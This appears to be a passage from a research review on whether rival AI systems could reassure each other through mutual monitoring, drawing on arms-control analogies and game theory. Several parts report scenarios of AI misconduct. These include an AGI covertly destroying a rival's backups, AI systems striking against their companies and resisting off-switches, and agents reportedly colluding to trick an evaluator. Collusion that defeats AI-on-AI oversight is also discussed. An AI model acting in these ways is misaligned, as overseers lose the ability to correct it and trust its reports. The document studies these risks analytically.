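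The standard for monitoring in Gan's model is also lower than most governments would set. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable would catch a cheater in time in only 32 per cent of cases. Raising that to 90 per cent would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times the level either country is willing to pay for. A government that feared even one successful breakout would probably not accept the odds of detection that are sufficient in the model.

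Another difficulty is that a country has to be willing to restart a dangerous race when it catches a cheater. In Gan's wider scenario, such a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe at the outset, and the leader would rather keep waiting. The threat to restart the race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, so with that risk included, the pause is supportable only from then until month 10.4.

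Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm to security from being watched, which is central to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Inspectors who look for secret training might also learn how a rival's models work or where its data centres are vulnerable. The required monitoring increases during the pause, so this harm would probably increase too, and the agreement could end earlier than Gan calculates. Equipment that halved the price of monitoring might not extend a pause if it also collected more secrets. Gan finds that if both countries also verify that they are doing equal safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and can be sustained until month 25.5.

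A limit on new chips might help more. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the two countries agree, which is why they have less time to respond. If they also stopped adding chips, the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking. Satellites and supply records could help check such a limit, because they reveal large new data centres much more readily than a secret training run in an existing one.

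## Whether AI systems could reassure each other by mutual monitoring

In the proposals to limit compute or pause AI development, people decide what to watch and how to respond. AI systems may come to make those decisions, either because they pursue their own goals or because they run a company, an agency or an army. An AI-run institution, where AI systems make the main decisions, could fear a rival for the same reasons the superpowers did. There is no history of such rivalries to study, so the literature consists mostly of formal models, small experiments and comparisons with states. Some of the boldest arguments appear only in blog posts.

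### Would superintelligences hide from each other?

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post on his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger applied the dark-forest argument to AI to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. He reasoned that if many superintelligences existed, one that tried to dominate would expose itself to attack by the others. Each would therefore have reason to gather enough resources for its own purposes, but not so many that the others noticed. Wenger found this somewhat reassuring.

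If every AI system hid, reassurance would be harder because none could tell a modest rival from a powerful one that hid well. A system that assumed the worst might strike as soon as it found another. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects that an AGI would secretly map a rival's data centres and backups, then destroy them all in an attack that might last seconds. People would see only an advanced AI system failing for no obvious reason. The writer also thinks a single system built to hunt others would be enough to make the rest strike first, but admits that this is all speculation and gives no example of such an attack.

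The plan requires both secrecy and near certainty, which are hard to combine. To be sure of finding every backup, the attacker would have to break into the rival's systems, where the rival might notice it. If it guessed, it could miss one. Offline backups would require a physical attack, which people would see even if they could not trace it. A system that feared falling behind might still take the risk.

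The attacker also has to consider who else is watching. Dam examined sixteen treatments of this choice and found that ten assume a fixed set of players. Dam drops that assumption and considers an agent that wants only to survive and has found another nearby. It can strike the other, cooperate with it or do neither. Agents it has not seen might then punish it, help it or attack the agent it found.

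In one of Dam's examples, the rival is certain to attack in every round after the first, and its attacks nearly always succeed. Over three rounds, an agent that strikes is alive at the start of 2.63 rounds on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is the better choice regardless of the agent's other beliefs only if it thinks the chance of an unseen agent getting involved is 44.5 per cent or less. This limit falls to 39.8 per cent with six rounds after the first, and to 3.9 per cent with two hundred.

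Dam proves that this limit is below one half for every course of action, unless the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it. The proof applies both to restraint and to attack, so it undermines the claim that striking is always rational but does not show that waiting is better. AI systems seem to fit the premise well, because software is easy to copy and no system could easily be sure it had found all the others.

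### Programs that can read each other

AI systems may have an advantage over governments because they can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who know nothing about each other should therefore both betray. A program called CliqueBot avoids this by cooperating only with an exact copy of itself.

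Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a more flexible program called DupocBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it betrays. Two DupocBots that can search through long enough proofs will both find one and cooperate, even though each seems to have to wait for a proof about the other. No opponent can exploit them. Duclaux and colleagues checked their framework with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

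Proving things about a large neural network is much harder than proving them about DupocBot. Even ordinary programs have been hard for other programs to analyze. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. The analysis worked so poorly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models have since become better at this, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes agents writing programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it.

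Glass replaced the code with short descriptions in ordinary language of how each player would treat others. When a player had a sum to split or keep, an AI model read both players' descriptions and applied the first player's rule. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared only with players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the sum came last. Players had a strong reason to be easy to read, because they lost about five times as much when refused a share as when giving one.

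In all these games, the rules guarantee that the code or description a player shows controls what the player does. Real rivals would need evidence about each other's machines to establish this, since a system could hand over harmless code and run different code.

### What a rival could count

Training a leading AI model takes a large site that, like a missile silo, is slow to build and visible from orbit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An AI system could watch data centres and chip sales at least as well as a government can.

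A trained model is a file, so it can be copied without constructing a new building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), checking how a model is used requires that inspectors know about every running copy and that the agreed oversight apply to each one. Developers could encrypt a model so that only certain chips could run it, but this would fail if someone broke the chips' security. Counting data centres would show roughly how much a rival could train or run, but not where the copies of its models were.

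Inspectors would also have trouble judging a copy once they had found it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as neutrons from a warhead, which experts can check against objective standards. Fujimoto and Benz do not think that methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks yet produce conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Advanced AI systems may become much better than people at examining one another, but they may also become better at deceiving one another, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster.

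### How much warning would there be?

Corona's delays did little harm because missile sites were slow to build. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which warning could be much shorter. One AGI leads and attacks as soon as it can, while a second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

A < L + D,

where A is the time needed to attack, L is how far the second system lags behind the first, and D is the time the second needs to prepare its defence. Suppose, for example, that the second system is four days behind and needs three days to prepare. An attack that takes ten days comes too late, but one that takes six succeeds. In one of their own illustrations, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the chance that only one system survives is at least 92 per cent.

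The model assumes that the leader will attack and that the two systems cannot bargain, so it cannot show whether monitoring would reassure them. It does show that for a warning to help, either it must let the weaker system defend itself sooner or the attack must take longer. Better computer security could slow the attack.

Seeing no activity on a computer network is less reassuring than seeing none at an airfield. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that an attacker may break into a system long before using that access, so the victim cannot be sure how secure its defences are. By the time the victim discovers the intrusion, the attacker may have finished preparing.

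Short warning times would also encourage rivals to automate their responses. In 1983 Petrov had time to doubt his satellites' warning, but a system that responded in seconds would have to judge for itself whether a warning was false. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated the simulated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now old, so the experiment is a reason to test current systems but not a good guide to how they would behave.

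### Backup copies as a second strike

An AI system's nearest equivalent to hidden missile submarines is a set of backup copies, which are cheap to make and can be kept offline. As with mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to find every one. Even A. Nobody concedes that hidden copies would make a system hard to destroy permanently.

A missile submarine carried its own weapons, but a backup copy of an AI system can do nothing until someone loads it onto working chips. A rival could therefore prevent retaliation by seizing or destroying the data centres, even if every backup survived. Backups would deter an attack only if enough computing capacity survived to restart them before the attacker had secured its position. Copies may also share a flaw that could let one method of attack work against all those connected to a network.

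Hidden copies of an AI system would protect their owner but make its rival harder to reassure. Satellites could at least count submarines in port, but an AI system can make another copy without a shipyard or a port. Rivals might therefore do better to count the chips that could run dormant copies than to try to count the copies themselves.

### When looking and breaking in are hard to tell apart

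A satellite can photograph a missile silo without touching it, but a software monitor usually has to read data from inside a rival's systems, and that access may also let it copy or alter the data. The rival cannot easily tell whether the access will be used for inspection or sabotage. The vague wording of the 1972 arms control agreements was enough for satellite cameras, which plainly damaged nothing, but rival AI systems would need a more exact rule.

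Researchers have written little about non-interference for software, so any proposal rests largely on analogy with the 1972 agreements. A workable rule would probably identify each monitor, specify what it could read, allow it to send out only an agreed report and forbid it to change anything. The host would promise not to disable the monitor, feed it false data or move the work elsewhere to avoid it. Either side could treat any undeclared program as an intruder, so the rule would protect much less than the 1972 ban did in practice.

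The two sides would still have to judge whether interference with monitoring was accidental. A routine security update could shut out a monitor, and stronger defences against spies might also block inspectors. The monitoring side might be unable to tell an accident from an attack, as with the infrared radiation that affected American satellites in 1975. AI rivals would need something like the Standing Consultative Commission, but it would have to work much faster.

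Sensors outside the software would avoid part of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than twenty ways to verify an agreement, including analogue sensors on AI chips that would help account for computing use. If a sensor can measure a chip but cannot send it commands, it resembles a satellite more than a software monitor does. But it would still need the host's permission, and the host could do forbidden work on chips without sensors.

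### Sharing evidence without sharing everything

An AI model is harder to inspect selectively than a nuclear plant. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, contain its abilities, knowledge and weaknesses together. A rival that examined them for hostile intentions could also copy them or look for ways to manipulate the model.

Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two AGIs could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the originals needed to reach a bargain. For example, they might reveal a system's chance of winning a war but not the secret technology behind it. Clifton draws on *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, in which DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can reveal private information on the condition that the other side commits to an agreement. Agents with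 this ability always have an outcome available that avoids wasteful conflict.

Real AI systems might not become transparent enough to reassure each other. A system that stopped to build a more transparent version of itself could fall behind its rival. Early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect each other, and a very complex system's willingness to fight might be too hard to summarise or verify. Clifton also warns that partial progress towards transparency could make conflict worse, since a system whose threats became more believable might make more of them.

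### A verifier that reports only compliance

A verifier could avoid some of these risks by measuring very little, as the INF scanner did. Belfield describes a similar check for AI chips, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the owner's secrets are protected, but the auditor cannot tell dangerous work from harmless work.

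For questions that are harder to define, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party. Both sides agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers. They then put their private data into a sealed computer, and the model can reply only with a permitted answer, such as yes or no. A regulator could use this to check whether a company stores customer data safely, without seeing the company's code.

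The model must not keep any of the data it processes, and both sides must be able to confirm that only the agreed answer leaves the computer. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into hardware that inspectors could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. A metal enclosure would block radio signals, and switching off the power would erase the computer's memory.

Shumailov and colleagues accept that relying on a trusted AI model would give weaker guarantees than cryptography, and that attackers might infer secrets from the computer's timing or power use. The models available when they wrote could also be unreliable. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash checked solutions to a colouring puzzle correctly only 35 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but both rivals would still have to trust whoever built and hosted the model.

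Each rival would suspect an AI verifier that the other had built. A neutral party could supply the verifier, if the rivals could find one. Publishing the verifier would let both sides inspect it, but a cheater could then use a private copy to find a way to fool it. The systems being monitored might deceive a less capable verifier, while a verifier as capable as they are might have goals of its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore makes the use of AI in verification depend on whether it can be competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

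Simple devices would probably be easier to agree on than an AI judge, even though they could check fewer things. Both AI parties might accept people as the builders, since people would belong to neither side, but only while the builders did not depend on one side for the design. A good device would not be enough by itself, because a verification system is only as robust as its weakest part, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out.

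### Intentions that change with power

Even an accurate verifier would mainly reveal what a rival can do now. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They write about governments, so their reasoning applies to AI systems only by analogy.

Patell and Guest argue that a state's present behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power, when nobody could punish it. They call this the power-shift problem. The state's intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or power changes the existing ones, which they call the type-shift problem.

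Gestures of goodwill do not solve the first problem, even when they require a large sacrifice. Suppose avoiding a war now is worth 20 to a peaceful state and 100 to an aggressive one that plans to attack later, once it is much stronger. Both would make a gesture that meant giving up 10, but only the aggressive state would make one that meant giving up 30. A gesture of any size therefore gives a rival no reassurance.

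Changing intentions are an even greater problem with AI systems, because developers can retrain them. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Inspectors would have to confirm repeatedly that the model in use was still the one they had examined. They would also have to examine its successors, since a peaceful system might help build an aggressive one. A system could refuse to build any successor that lacked the same guarantees, but Patell and Guest warn that this could lock in bad principles and prevent people from correcting mistakes.

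A more promising approach is to put something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips somewhere it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, its hosts could seize or destroy the chips. Rival AI systems could host part of each other's computing capacity in the same way. But the arrangement would be weakest when the danger was greatest, because a system on the verge of overwhelming power might be willing to lose the chips or able to take them back.

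Complete reassurance may be unnecessary. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether AI can deliver overwhelming power, or whether the leader would use it to destroy them. A government with such doubts might need only a little more confidence to decide against a preventive war. The same could be true of an AI system if it regarded war as costly and uncertain.

### Which causes of war could monitoring remove?

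Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between AI systems and people. In this theory, two sides can divide a pot of resources or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of the pot. Suppose the pot is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

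If one side thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other puts its own chance at 70 per cent, they expect 0.64 and 0.56 from a war. Together that is 1.2, more than the whole pot, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. Test scores do not translate into chances of victory, the two sides have never fought, and they may analyse the same information very differently.

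Two AI systems might reason more alike, so monitoring could help them agree on who would win a war. It would do less to address an expected shift in power, which is the motive for a preventive war. For example, two systems that will divide a pot today and in ten later rounds might be evenly matched now, but one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war by the later rounds.

If the other system fights now, it can expect 0.4 a round, or 4.4 in total. If it waits, its stronger rival can insist on at least 0.72 of every later pot, leaving it at most 0.28. Even if it receives all of today's pot, it can expect no more than 3.8 in total from waiting. In this example, accurate monitoring would confirm that it should attack.

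Goldstein proposes limits on improvements in AI capabilities, and monitoring could help enforce them. But an AI system would probably want to improve itself to pursue its goals more effectively, and any bargain that allowed some improvement would also allow some shift in power. An off-switch would also shift power, because a system that accepts one becomes weaker.

Goldstein also worries about how a war might spread once it began. Human enemies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or spared civilians because both sides recognised the limit. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, which makes such limits harder to find in a war between AI systems and people. Two AI systems might recognise limits of their own, such as not attacking backups or declared monitors, but this is a guess.

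### Whose safety would it serve?

People would have good reason to want AI systems to avoid war with each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several AGIs would probably be safer for humanity than one, if they did not fight persistently. If each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single ruling AGI would probably be unfriendly, but a large population would include some friendly systems that could advocate for humanity. Mutual monitoring could make conflict less likely, but the argument for several AGIs is weaker if the unfriendly majority can act together.

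Wenger acknowledges that several superintelligences might unite against humanity. Goldstein describes how AI systems could begin by going on strike against the companies that employ them, then pool resources and eventually protect one another by force. This cooperation would be easier if the systems could verify each other's promises.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how transparency affects cooperation in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas where each program received only partial information about its opponent. When the programs knew more, they could sustain more cooperation, and cooperation became more common as successful strategies spread. The researchers treat this cooperation as collusion, because many safety methods use one AI system to check another and fail if the two protect each other. They also cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing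 AI models. Agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

The simulated programs were much simpler than real AI agents, so the experiments do not show how strong the effect would be in practice. But they support Duclaux and colleagues' suggestion that designers should control how much AI agents can learn about one another. That advice conflicts with what rival AI systems would need to stop fearing an attack.

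A verifier that reported only whether an AI system complied with an agreed limit could reassure a rival while giving it little help in planning joint action. People could also insist on receiving every report that AI systems exchanged, much as any member of the Open Skies Treaty could buy the pictures from any flight. This would protect people only if they could understand the reports and the systems had no other way to communicate.
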